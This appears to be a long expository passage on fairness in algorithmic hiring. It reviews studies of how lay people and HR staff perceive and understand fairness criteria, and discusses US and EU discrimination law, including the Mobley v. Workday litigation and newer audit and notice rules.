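Little recent research on hiring tests whether people object in principle or because of the harm they expect. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of how an on-screen interviewer's appearance affects people's views of AI hiring, describes fairness research in this field as narrow. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* notes a shortage of studies that compare the fairness of human, automated and combined decisions. The 2025 hiring experiment on affirmative algorithms by Lima and colleagues comes closer because it varied which groups a program favoured, but participants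 never learned whether any of the programs used race or sex as an input.

A better experiment would independently vary whether a hiring program uses applicants' sex, how many women it selects and how accurate it is. Suppose a firm has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, equally qualified on the whole, and 400 interviews to offer. Its old program ignored sex, and 300 of the 400 people it picked could do the job. Each participant reads about one possible replacement, which either uses applicants' sex or ignores it. The replacement selects 150, 200 or 250 women and fills the remaining places with men. Either 300 or 340 of the people it picks can do the job. All 12 versions are automated, so a general dislike of software would affect them equally.

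| Main reason for objecting | Expected pattern in the fairness ratings |
|---|---|
| Using sex is wrong in itself | Programs that use sex score lower, however many women they interview and however accurate they are |
| Women will lose out | Scores rise with the number of women interviewed, whether or not the program uses sex |
| Either sex may lose out | Scores are highest when 200 women and 200 men get interviews |
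| Sex is irrelevant to the job | Programs that use sex score lower at 300 able people, but the penalty shrinks or disappears at 340 |

The most informative comparison is between two hiring programs that each interview 200 women and 200 men, pick equally able people, and differ only in whether they use sex. Harm to women as a group can't explain a preference for the program that ignores sex. Nyarko and colleagues included a similar pair in their pretrial survey, in which both tools released half of the Black defendants and half of the white defendants. Average support for the race-based tool was lower in that version than after the passage about harm, which had brought opinion roughly to neutral. This is weak evidence that some people prefer a tool that ignores race even when the totals for each group are the same.

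The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with race, because people in the pretrial survey objected much more to using race than gender. They should also ask some participants to imagine being one of the applicants, since the selectors and the rejected workers in the dog-labelling experiment disagreed about what accuracy justifies. Lima and colleagues calculated that they needed 67 people per version to detect a medium-sized difference, so 12 versions would require about 800 people for each attribute, fewer than took part in the pretrial survey. More people would be needed to measure precisely how much an increase in accuracy reduces the objection to using sex.

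## Should people's judgements decide which fairness criterion is used?

People who object to the use of sex or race in hiring seldom have a formula in mind. Most of their arguments roughly match a formal fairness criterion, but each criterion leaves out part of the argument.

| Lay argument | Nearest criterion | What the criterion leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "It has nothing to do with the job" | Blindness | Other irrelevant inputs, such as the length of a commute |
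| "It is none of their business" | Blindness | Private facts that the rest of the file reveals |
| "Nobody chose it" | Counterfactual fairness | Unchosen traits that aren't on the list of attributes, such as introversion |
| "Judge me, not my group" | Individual fairness | Whatever the measure of similarity ignores, such as the reason for a career gap |
| "It repeats an old wrong" | Demographic parity | Whether the people selected are the ones whom past exclusion held back |
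| "Qualified people deserve an equal chance" | Equal opportunity | Capable people whom the employer's measure counts as unqualified |
| "A score should mean the same for everyone" | Calibration | Differences between people who get the same score |
| "A program can't see what is special about me" | None | All the criteria compare scores or results, so none covers how well a program understands an unusual career |

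One person can hold several of these views and apply them to different facts about an applicant. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how lay people assess a credit-scoring system, one participant wanted similar treatment for people with similar credit histories and equal opportunity for foreign workers. For gender, the same participant chose equal approval rates among otherwise comparable people, and for loan purpose, a custom rule. Participants overall chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), followed by custom rules (28) and equal opportunity (20). Experts more often use demographic parity.

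An employer can't satisfy all these people with one criterion, and it usually can't meet all the criteria at once when base rates differ between groups. Someone has to choose which criteria to use, and researchers disagree about how much the views of applicants and the public should count.

### Why affected people should have a say

Choosing a fairness criterion means deciding whose interests come first. A data scientist can prove that the interests of qualified applicants and employers conflict, but the proof doesn't show whose should come first. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, Szafran and Bach (2024) argue that automated systems are likely to reflect the interests of the people who develop them. They question how far the public can regard a system as fair when a small group has chosen its fairness criteria.

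Szafran and Bach also collected evidence of what such a group might overlook. In July 2021, members of a randomly sampled German survey panel rated automated decisions in several settings and explained their ratings. Szafran and Bach sorted 3,697 written answers into 23 topics. The formal criteria don't cover many of these topics, such as the part humans play in a decision and the effects of AI on society.

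Affected people also know things that developers don't. A woman who has returned to work after five years of childcare knows what she did in that time, and an applicant who uses a screen reader knows why the timed game took so long. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) argues for letting such people write their own measurable criteria, because experts may misinterpret other people's values when translating them into formulas.

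Employers also have a practical reason to care about people's judgements. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of what people think of automated decisions. In the few that looked at consequences for employers, people who thought an algorithmic process unfair were less attracted to the organisation and less inclined to pursue a job there. One study also found that people who felt badly treated were more likely to consider suing. These were mostly stated intentions, and people who need work may apply anyway. Wanting to avoid these reactions is also only a reason to look fair, which an employer can sometimes do without being fair.

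### Four notices about a hiring algorithm

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, tested how applicants might react if an employer announced its fairness criterion. They recruited full-time workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined finding a suitable job advert with a notice about the company's use of algorithms to screen applicants. Everyone read that the company had designed the algorithms for fair and inclusive recruitment with respect to race, gender, age and other protected characteristics. A control group read nothing more, and the other three groups each read one addition:

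- *Blindness*: the algorithms do not consider these characteristics, and so "ensure that applicants are treated equally".
- *Demographic parity*: the algorithms continually check for disparities to ensure equal outcomes. For example, Black and white applicants have similar rates of selection for interview.
- *Equal opportunity*: the algorithms continually check for disparities to ensure equal opportunities. For example, qualified Black and white applicants have similar rates of selection for interview.

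Participants then rated the algorithms and the company on five-point scales. Procedural fairness concerns how the algorithms reach decisions, and distributive fairness concerns the decisions themselves.

| Average rating | Control | Blindness | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | 3.35 | 3.57 | 3.31 | 3.39 |
| Distributive fairness | 3.37 | 3.57 | 3.31 | 3.39 |
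| Attractiveness of the employer | 3.34 | 3.40 | 3.19 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the employer | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| Interest in applying | 2.86 | 2.97 | 2.76 | 2.81 |

Morse and colleagues describe a sample of 575 participants, but their four groups add up to 557, which is the number they use in the analyses. They don't explain the missing 18. They also give an average of 3.66 for the overall fairness of demographic parity, which must be a misprint, because the average for the whole sample implies a figure of about 3.4.

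Only the blindness notice clearly raised fairness ratings. It increased ratings of procedural fairness by a modest 0.22 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. This contradicted earlier theoretical work by two of the researchers, who had expected people to see blindness as the least procedurally fair of the three criteria and equal opportunity as the most.

The notices had less effect on opinions of the company. None of them significantly changed how attractive or trustworthy people thought it was, and there was only weak evidence that blindness made people more interested in applying. People who rated the algorithms as fairer were also more interested in applying, but a general liking for AI may explain both. When Morse and colleagues analysed men separately from women and non-binary people, blindness significantly raised fairness ratings only in the second group. They did not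 report directly testing whether the two groups differed.

The study provides little evidence about demographic parity and equal opportunity, because participants probably didn't grasp what was distinctive about them. When asked whether the algorithms would ensure equal outcomes for different groups, readers of the parity notice gave an average rating of 3.68 and the control group 3.45, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for equal opportunity was similar, at 3.85 against 3.64. The control notice promised fair recruitment, so its readers could reasonably assume that the company would check its results. By contrast, when asked whether the algorithms were blind, readers of the blindness notice gave an average of 3.93, far above the control group's 2.74.

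On average, people rated the equal-opportunity algorithm slightly fairer than the control, although Morse and colleagues report the opposite. The discrepancy probably comes from how they coded the groups in their statistical model, which compares each notice with the average of all four groups instead of with the control.

Even the preference for blindness is hard to interpret. The notice stated as a fact that blindness ensures equal treatment, but a blind program can still mark women down for career gaps. Participants were therefore rating a benefit that blindness often doesn't provide. An employer that relied on these ratings could attract applicants by advertising blindness while its selection rates for men and women remained very different.

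### Do people understand the criteria?

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, gave each of 349 American adults one of four fairness rules for a hiring manager, explained in plain words and pictures, and asked nine questions to test their understanding of it. One question was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. Demographic parity doesn't allow this when base rates differ, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) points out. In the earlier pool of 200 applicants, with 60 qualified people in A and 30 in B, a firm with 90 jobs would make 45 offers to each group, so 15 offers would go to unqualified people in B while 15 qualified people in A got none.

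The average score was 53%, after the researchers dropped the questions that didn't measure understanding consistently. Most of the original questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have produced a good part of that score. The hardest rule was a version of equal opportunity stated in terms of rejections, which requires that equal shares of qualified men and qualified women get no offer. Scores for it were 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity, after allowing for education. Several participants couldn't see why the firm would turn down qualified people at all. Some of the difficulty comes from the wording, because the rule is equivalent to one about equal chances of an offer. If a firm rejects a third of the qualified people in each group, it selects the other two thirds.

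Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the rule were unrelated to their scores. The Dutch hiring professionals described earlier rated their own understanding of demographic parity and equal opportunity highly, but they may have misjudged it, although they had longer explanations and could ask questions. Saha and colleagues also found that people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. The relationship was weak, but it suggests that some people who approve of a criterion haven't noticed its drawbacks.

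A newer study found similar results among people closer to recruitment. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with HR experts to build a dashboard that measures the fairness of software for suggesting vacancies to job seekers. The data described 10,000 invented candidates and contained deliberate biases. Then 35 other HR employees and 35 job seekers used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and took a comprehension test before and after.

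Participants each chose an attribute, and 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that the software treated worst on it. Fourteen gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. But the median score on the test was only 43%, up from 40% beforehand, and people who scored higher were no more likely to find the right group. Those who found it had spent longer on the task. HR employees did no better than job seekers. Participants' confidence depended mostly on how familiar they already were with graphs, statistics and fairness measures, and was only weakly related to their scores.

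The test mainly covered the dashboard's combined fairness score, and only 16% of the marks were for defining the four measures behind it, so a low mark may reflect an unfamiliar tool as much as a misunderstood criterion. Experts make mistakes too. Verheyden and colleagues define their "impact ratio" in the same way as the ratio in the four-fifths rule, so a low value is the warning sign. Later, they describe someone who thinks a high ratio means the algorithm is fair, which is correct by their own definition, but they present it as a mistake that could mislead a group discussion.

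These studies are a strong objection to treating a quick survey as the public's choice of criterion, but a weaker one to consulting people at all. Someone who can't say what equal opportunity implies about rejected applicants may still have a clear and reasonable view about whether she should be denied an interview because of a career gap.

### Disagreement and self-interest

Even people who understand the criteria may prefer different ones in different settings. Starke and colleagues describe a study in which demographic parity best matched most participants' choices about predicting crime and skin cancer. In two studies of lending, people preferred to divide the money in proportion to each applicant's chance of repaying it. Students in another study couldn't agree on a rule for allocating coursework topics. Almost all the 39 studies took place in Western democracies, 23 of them in the United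 States, so even consistent findings might not hold elsewhere.

People also judge a procedure by how it treats them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 579 Mechanical Turk workers about a new algorithm for awarding the site's "Master" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more. Some workers saw error rates that were nearly equal across groups, while others saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers then told each worker, at random, that they had passed or failed.

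Failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered them by 0.40. Describing the algorithm as more transparent, or giving humans a larger part in the decision, made no significant difference overall. Some workers who failed may have had good reason to doubt the algorithm, because they knew the quality of their own work. But failing also lowered the ratings of workers who had expected to fail, so surprise at an apparent mistake can't fully explain the effect.

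Self-interest can bias the answers when an employer asks its applicants about fairness. A firm with 10,000 applicants for 100 posts will hear mostly from people it rejected, and if it asks only its new staff, it will hear from people who have reason to be pleased. Asking before anyone knows the result would reduce this bias but not remove it, because applicants can often guess which criterion would favour them. But the workers also cared about unequal error rates, so self-interest isn't the only influence.

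People's judgements also vary with their political views and experience. For *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 Americans how fair it was for a bail algorithm to use each of eight inputs, including race, gender and past offences. People on the left generally thought the inputs less fair than people on the right did, and people with closely related experience also judged them differently from everyone else. A panel's verdict could therefore depend on who is on it. But people across the political spectrum ranked the inputs in much the same order, so a mixed panel may find it easier to agree on which inputs are worst than on how many to forbid.

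### What people read beforehand

An organiser who wants informed opinions has to decide what information to give people. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested one obvious option, telling people about past discrimination. All 716 American participants read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified white applicants. Half of them first read two paragraphs about companies' long history of discriminating against Black applicants, which continues today. Some in each half also learned that the algorithm copies past human decisions, or that it can perpetuate human biases.

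The history did not change the average fairness rating, because it raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. The table gives ratings of the algorithm's procedure on a scale from −3 to 3, calculated from the statistical model that Lima and colleagues published.

| Participants | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.11 | −1.47 |
| All others | −1.46 | −1.08 |

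The history made white participants more critical of the algorithm and more in favour of banning it, and had the opposite effect on participants from minority groups. The shifts were small, and every group still judged the algorithm unfair. Only 127 of the 344 participants in the second row were Black, but the main findings held when the researchers divided people into narrower racial groups.

Lima and colleagues suggest that the history may have reminded white participants of an injustice they seldom experience. It may have drawn other participants' attention to prejudiced human recruiters, making even a biased algorithm look better by comparison. The experiment doesn't establish either explanation. The history didn't change how strongly people believed that racial injustice exists, so it probably didn't work by teaching them something new.

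Explaining how the algorithm worked improved understanding but had little effect on ratings. The main exception was that white participants who learned that algorithms can perpetuate bias thought the scores were less fair and trusted the algorithm less.

Leaving history out is also a choice about what people should have in mind, so an organiser can't avoid this problem that way. The organiser can show the material to people with different views beforehand, and report results for each group as well as the average, because the average alone would have completely hidden the disagreement in this experiment.

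### Evidence, constraint or final say

How much these problems matter depends on what an employer does with people's judgements. It can treat them as evidence to weigh along with audits and data about the job. It can treat them as a constraint, choosing the criterion itself but ruling out any that the affected people firmly reject. Or it can adopt whichever criterion most people prefer.

Giving people the final say is the hardest option to defend. Suppose a firm lets 1,000 applicants vote on whether to keep a timed game that puts screen-reader users at a disadvantage. If 20 of them use screen readers, the other 980 can outvote them, and each of the 980 gains slightly from keeping the game. Giving disabled applicants more votes might protect them, but someone would have to decide how many, and the vote can't settle that. Small changes in the wording of the question or in the background reading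 given to voters could also change the result. Defenders of a vote can reply that leaving the decision to experts isn't neutral, because experts also have interests and make mistakes. That is a good argument against giving experts sole control, but it doesn't show that a majority is right about a minority's complaint.

People's judgements work better as a constraint when they are about particular inputs. In the dog-labelling experiment described earlier, many rejected workers seemed unconvinced that an algorithm should use their parents' income, even when they read that it improved accuracy. An employer could drop such an input and measure how much accuracy the algorithm loses. In the bail survey, people with different politics ranked inputs similarly, which suggests that they could agree on a short list of inputs to exclude. People need a correct explanation of how the software works before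 they judge it, because even a firm objection should carry less weight when it depends on a mistake.

A judgement is most useful as evidence when the employer separates the value in it from any factual assumption. Someone who prefers a blind program may care that nobody loses a job because of her sex, and assume that deleting the sex field will prevent this. She has as much authority as anyone on the value, but an audit can test the assumption. In the pretrial experiment by Nyarko and colleagues, many participants gave up their preference for blindness after reading that it could hurt the people they wanted to protect. An employer that only counts votes for blindness would miss how many of them depend on such an assumption.

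Unlike a rating scale, discussion can bring out these reasons. *EARN Fairness* (2024) describes a process in which people learn about several fairness measures, choose between them, and then negotiate a group choice. When considering loans, some participants liked equal opportunity because it concerns only qualified people, while others rejected it for that reason because they wanted fairness for everyone. In hiring, the second group's worry is serious if the firm's measure of "qualified" overlooks capable people.

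Verheyden and colleagues propose briefly testing people's understanding before such discussions, and giving less weight to the opinions of those who do badly. This would stop people who are confident but mistaken from dominating the group. But in the study by Saha and colleagues, people with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school, other things being equal. Weighting opinions by test score would therefore reduce the influence of less educated applicants, who may have the most to lose from automated screening. It would be fairer to use the test to find out which explanations people haven't understood, and to improve them before the group decides.

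A group that still disagrees can use more than one measure. Kaya and Bogers matched the needs of each group they interviewed at the Danish recruitment agency to a set of fairness measures, and plan to use them in regular audits of both the software and the recruiters' choices. The audits can report both equal opportunity for job seekers and precision for client companies. When the two conflict, the agency still has to decide which to give up, and job seekers can challenge that decision only if the agency tells them what it decided and why.

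## What the law forbids and who answers for a screening tool

American and European law each combine two views of fair hiring. The ban on direct discrimination comes close to requiring blindness, because an employer may not mark a woman down for her sex even if sex improves the prediction. The ban on indirect discrimination concerns gaps in results between groups, but an employer can defend a gap by showing that the criterion behind it matters for the job. Neither ban requires equal selection rates, equal opportunity in the technical sense, or calibration.

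### Direct discrimination in the United States

Three federal statutes cover most cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled people.

Employers seldom admit to discrimination, so courts let applicants prove it with circumstantial evidence. The Supreme Court set out the steps in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). A woman alleging sex discrimination first shows that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her and kept looking. The employer must then give a lawful reason, such as another candidate's longer experience. She wins if she persuades the court that this reason is a pretext and that her sex was the real reason. Men and white applicants can sue on the same terms, as the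 Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

An applicant doesn't need these steps if the employer openly treats men and women differently, for instance by entering sex into a scoring program. Accurate statistics don't excuse the different treatment. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer made women pay about 15% more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistics but still found discrimination, because many women die younger than the average man and the statute protects individuals. An employer that used sex to interpret a career gap, as in the earlier example, would therefore run a serious legal risk, even though the blind program would have rejected the same men.

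Direct discrimination is much harder to prove when a program has found the pattern itself. Nobody programmed Amazon's models to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", so an applicant would have struggled to show that anyone intended to discriminate.

### Indirect discrimination in the United States

The Supreme Court first recognised indirect discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them already did well, and the requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, sets out the three stages of such a claim.

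Suppose a program deducts ten points for a career gap. To challenge the deduction under Title VII, a rejected woman must first identify it and show that it causes a significant difference between women's and men's results. If she can't separate the deduction from the rest of the program, she can challenge the whole process as one practice, which helps when a model combines thousands of inputs. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, perhaps with evidence that people with career gaps perform worse. Even if the employer shows this, she can win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less effect on women.

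The third stage could matter a lot for software, because developers can often find several equally accurate models with different effects on each group. But an applicant can't find a better model without access to the data and the program, so in practice she has to sue and get far enough for a court to order the other side to hand them over.

The four-fifths rule is helpful but not decisive at the first stage, because it comes from agency guidelines rather than Title VII. An employer can win or lose whether or not it meets the rule. If the EEOC completes its plan to rescind the guidelines, the rule will lose its official backing, but applicants can still use statistics to prove a disparity.

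In age discrimination claims under the ADEA, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. For disability claims, the ADA prohibits criteria that screen out even one disabled person, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. This helps applicants whose group is too small to show a statistical disparity.

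### Why an employer can't just adjust the scores

In the 1980s many state job services reported an applicant's aptitude score as a percentile within the applicant's own racial group. A Black applicant could therefore rank above a white applicant with the same raw score. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the Act, employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different pass marks or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

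The ban applies even when a test understates a group's ability. An employer that knew its test scored women three points too low could not add three points to every woman's score or set a lower pass mark for women. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using different pass marks as a way to use an accurate prediction fairly. The ban does not cover age or disability, and the ADA often requires different treatment, such as extra time on a test. Courts have not settled whether a program's score for a résumé counts as a "test".

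*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after seeing a test's results. The city of New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. Of the 43 white candidates, 25 passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The top ten, the only people eligible for the eight vacancies, were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a claim of indirect discrimination, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that discarding the results because of race was direct discrimination unless the city had a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise lose an indirect discrimination case. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the exam might have been job-related and the city might have had no better alternative.

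But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. So an employer takes much less risk if it compares two screening programs during development and chooses the one with the smaller gap than if it discards a finished ranking. It is less clear whether a developer may use applicants' sex during training to push a blind program towards equal results.

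American law leaves some room for redress. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county agency had promoted Diane Joyce, who scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who scored 75. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The Supreme Court upheld the promotion because sex was one factor among several in a flexible, temporary plan. The decision still stands, but it offers little support for a program that gives every woman extra points. Such a program looks much more like what Congress banned in 1991.

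### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government now opposes liability for indirect discrimination. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the change. In January 2025 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on how the law applies to hiring algorithms. In April President Trump's Executive Order 14281 declared a policy of eliminating such liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. In December the Justice Department repealed its own rules on indirect discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The department went further in its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, described earlier.

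Title VII still provides for indirect discrimination claims, as Chang points out, and applicants can bring them without the government's support. But they have to pay for the experts and litigation themselves or find lawyers who will, and a claim about software can be expensive to prove.

### Discrimination law in the European Union

EU directives define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. An applicant doesn't have to prove intent. Business needs generally don't justify direct discrimination, though there are narrow exceptions for genuine job requirements and a wider one for age. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even if no man applied. If a program penalised maternity leave, an employer would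 therefore find it hard to argue that the program merely used a neutral proxy.

Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule would put a group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Because the test is whether the rule "would" disadvantage a group, an applicant may be able to argue from how the rule works, without statistics on its results. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

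She may still have trouble getting those facts. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer in Germany applied twice to a company for a job that matched her experience, and the company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. The Court of Justice held that she had no right under the directives to learn whom the company had hired, but that a court could count a complete refusal to disclose information against the employer.

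The EU permits more positive action than the 1991 American ban does, but within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer also had to consider whether anything specific to the individual man outweighed it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that put a less qualified candidate first. An affirmative program could therefore break ties in favour of women if someone properly considered each man it had ranked second. Without that check, it would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*.

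### Mobley v. Workday

These laws mainly concern employers, but a vendor's software may do most of the sorting of applicants. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. HR Dive, a trade news site, reports that he inferred the rejections were automated because they often came immediately or in the middle of the night. He sued Workday, but none of the employers, in February 2023.

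The speed suggests that software was involved but not that it scored him, since a simple yes-or-no question can end an application just as fast. The number of rejections is also ambiguous. The plaintiffs say that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, according to a Reuters report that Columbus' BIN 1230 relayed in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). If every application had the same chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get none. On a platform of this size, that would still be many people, and some jobs are far harder to get than others.

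**Who counts as the employer.** Workday first argued that it supplied software and was not an employment agency, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. In January 2024 the court agreed that Mobley had not shown otherwise, but let him amend his claim. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, and all three federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory in July 2024. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of indirect discrimination, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination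 Liability* (2024), so Mobley doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday wanted to exclude him.

An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but employers can't inspect or direct Workday's algorithms. Chang replies that the right to control is what matters, and that employers keep it because they can switch features off, overrule a result or cancel the contract. Chang would not extend liability to a vendor that supplies only a database and does no scoring. Chang also argues that the theory survives the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidance because it depends on the wording of the statutes and ordinary agency law. This is a good reading of the text, but no appeals court has yet tested it in this case.

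In May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). The order covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares a job advert with an application and labels the match strong, good, fair or low. Workday said it recommended nobody, but the judge answered that a "low" label could amount to a denied recommendation even if the software never rejected anyone by itself. Workday also objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, and she replied that widespread alleged discrimination was no reason not to notify them.

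This ruling was preliminary and did not find that Workday had discriminated. Its only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify others. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard as a "low bar". In July 2025 the judge refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).

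Workday then argued that the ADEA doesn't let job applicants claim indirect discrimination. HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view. Judge Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case had finished, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A later appeal could still end the age claim without a ruling on whether the software disadvantages older people.

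**The June 2026 ruling.** By 2026 the case had three more named plaintiffs and new claims of sex discrimination and violations of California law. On 22 June Judge Lin let most of the amended case continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes her order. She held that California's employment discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that Workday is liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too.

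The judge also kept a disability claim based on proxies. Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The plaintiffs had not asked permission to add a claim about Asian American applicants or a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff, so the judge struck out both.

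Workday calls the claims false and says its customers make the hiring decisions. It also says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That is a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination, but not to one of indirect discrimination, which can rest on proxies such as employment gaps caused by illness. The plaintiffs similarly argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race.

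**The November 2026 filings.** On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two court filings, in which Workday makes these arguments:

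- The classes would take in millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and a court would have to examine each job separately because recruiters there made the decisions.
- The three disputed features came from two companies, used different training data, and worked only when a customer switched them on.
- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that any of the features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
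- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't.

The last point weakens any inference from rejections alone, since most applicants are rejected or hear nothing wherever they apply. It doesn't show that the features have no effect, which would require comparing how often similar older and younger applicants advanced. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to show a disparity. An expert might estimate ages from graduation dates. In a case against Google, another judge in the same district allowed that method for identifying older applicants.

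Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still sue individually, but few could afford to. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage any group.

### Rules about testing, notice and explanation

A lawsuit begins after the harm, and only if an applicant suspects it. Several newer laws require employers or vendors to act earlier, though some took effect later than planned.

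| Rule | Start | Fairness measure | What an applicant can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforcement from July 2023 | Ratios of selection or scoring rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | That the employer uses a tool, and its overall results |
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | The ordinary tests for discrimination | Little without a complaint or lawsuit |
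| California privacy regulations | January 2027 for tools already in use | None | How the tool worked in her case, on request |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 2026 | Discriminatory effect, and a ban on postcodes as proxies | That the employer uses AI |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | January 2027, after two changes | None | The tool's part in an adverse decision |
| Connecticut SB 5 | October 2026 for the rule on defences | The ordinary tests for discrimination | Nothing from that rule |
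| EU AI Act, hiring provisions | December 2027, moved from August 2026 | None, but vendors must check their data for bias | The tool's role and the main reasons for the decision |

New York City's law uses the most specific measure. An employer must have an independent auditor test its tool each year, publish a summary and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten working days before using it. The summary must include the ratios between groups, but the law doesn't stop the employer from using a tool with a low ratio. The audit covers sex, race and their combinations but not age or disability, so it could not reveal the age discrimination alleged against Workday. In some cases the audit may use other employers' data, and the results can differ a good deal from the employer's own.

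The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has to find the violations first. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had been relying mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to find employers who never told applicants about the tool.

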